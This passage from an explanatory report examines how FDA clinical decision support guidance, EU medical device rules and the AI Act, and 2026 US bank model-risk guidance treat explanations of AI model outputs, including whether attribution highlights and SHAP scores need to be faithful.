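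Word highlights could provide some of this information, but the FDA doesn't ask developers to show that highlights are faithful. It says only that usability testing may sometimes be needed to check whether clinicians can use the information. Clinicians could follow a highlight on "cough" in the invented pneumonia note, and the highlight might well pass a usability test. The statute refers to the basis for the recommendation, so an explanation that misstates that basis should not qualify, but a developer could follow the recommended steps without discovering the error.

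The FDA recommends providing both validation information for the whole model and explanations of single predictions. Much of the recommended information concerns validation, which Ghassemi and her co-authors preferred to explanations of single predictions.

An explanation can't make software for urgent decisions meet the independent-review condition. The FDA considers that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time for such a review and is more likely to follow an automated suggestion. A classifier that warns of imminent death in intensive care would therefore probably fail the condition even if its highlights were perfectly accurate.

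Lawyers and insurers disagree about how strict the 2026 guidance is. Snell & Wilmer's *FDA Issues Key Updates to CDS Software Guidance* predicts that opaque models will find it harder to qualify unless they include explanations that clinicians can assess. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* argues that developers have more freedom, because they can now describe their "general approach" instead of the detailed logic. The guidance supports Medmarc on how to describe the algorithm, since a summary is enough. But the FDA also recommends patient-specific information, and a general summary wouldn't explain why the software flagged a particular patient.

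In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software intended for diagnosis or treatment. It requires reliable and repeatable performance and instructions that describe the device's limitations, but it doesn't give clinicians or patients a right to an explanation of a single output. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. It doesn't specify how to test an attribution score.

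### Bank supervisors and model risk

Banks also have to consider what their supervisors expect of a model, even when no one is owed an explanation. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other two main US banking agencies jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced their 2011 guidance. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that independent experts challenge a model's design and that banks compare the model's outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it after it goes into use.

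The guidance mentions explanations only briefly. A bank checking whether a model's design is sound may find "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models more practical than a theoretical analysis. The guidance doesn't define these measures or address whether they are faithful. A bank could therefore use SHAP scores as evidence that a fraud classifier is sound without testing the scores, though an expert reviewer would have good grounds to object.

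The guidance covers AI models except generative and agentic ones, which it excludes as too new. It therefore applies to a fine-tuned encoder that flags suspicious messages, but not to a generative model that a bank prompts to do the same job. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to choose suitable controls for tools outside the guidance.

The legal duties to give reasons also cover models from outside suppliers, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. A bank without access to the code can still use perturbation methods and deletion tests if the model returns probabilities.

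None of this is enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on legal violations or unsafe practices. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, also rescinds 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring. It announces a plan to ask for public comments on how banks use AI, including generative models.
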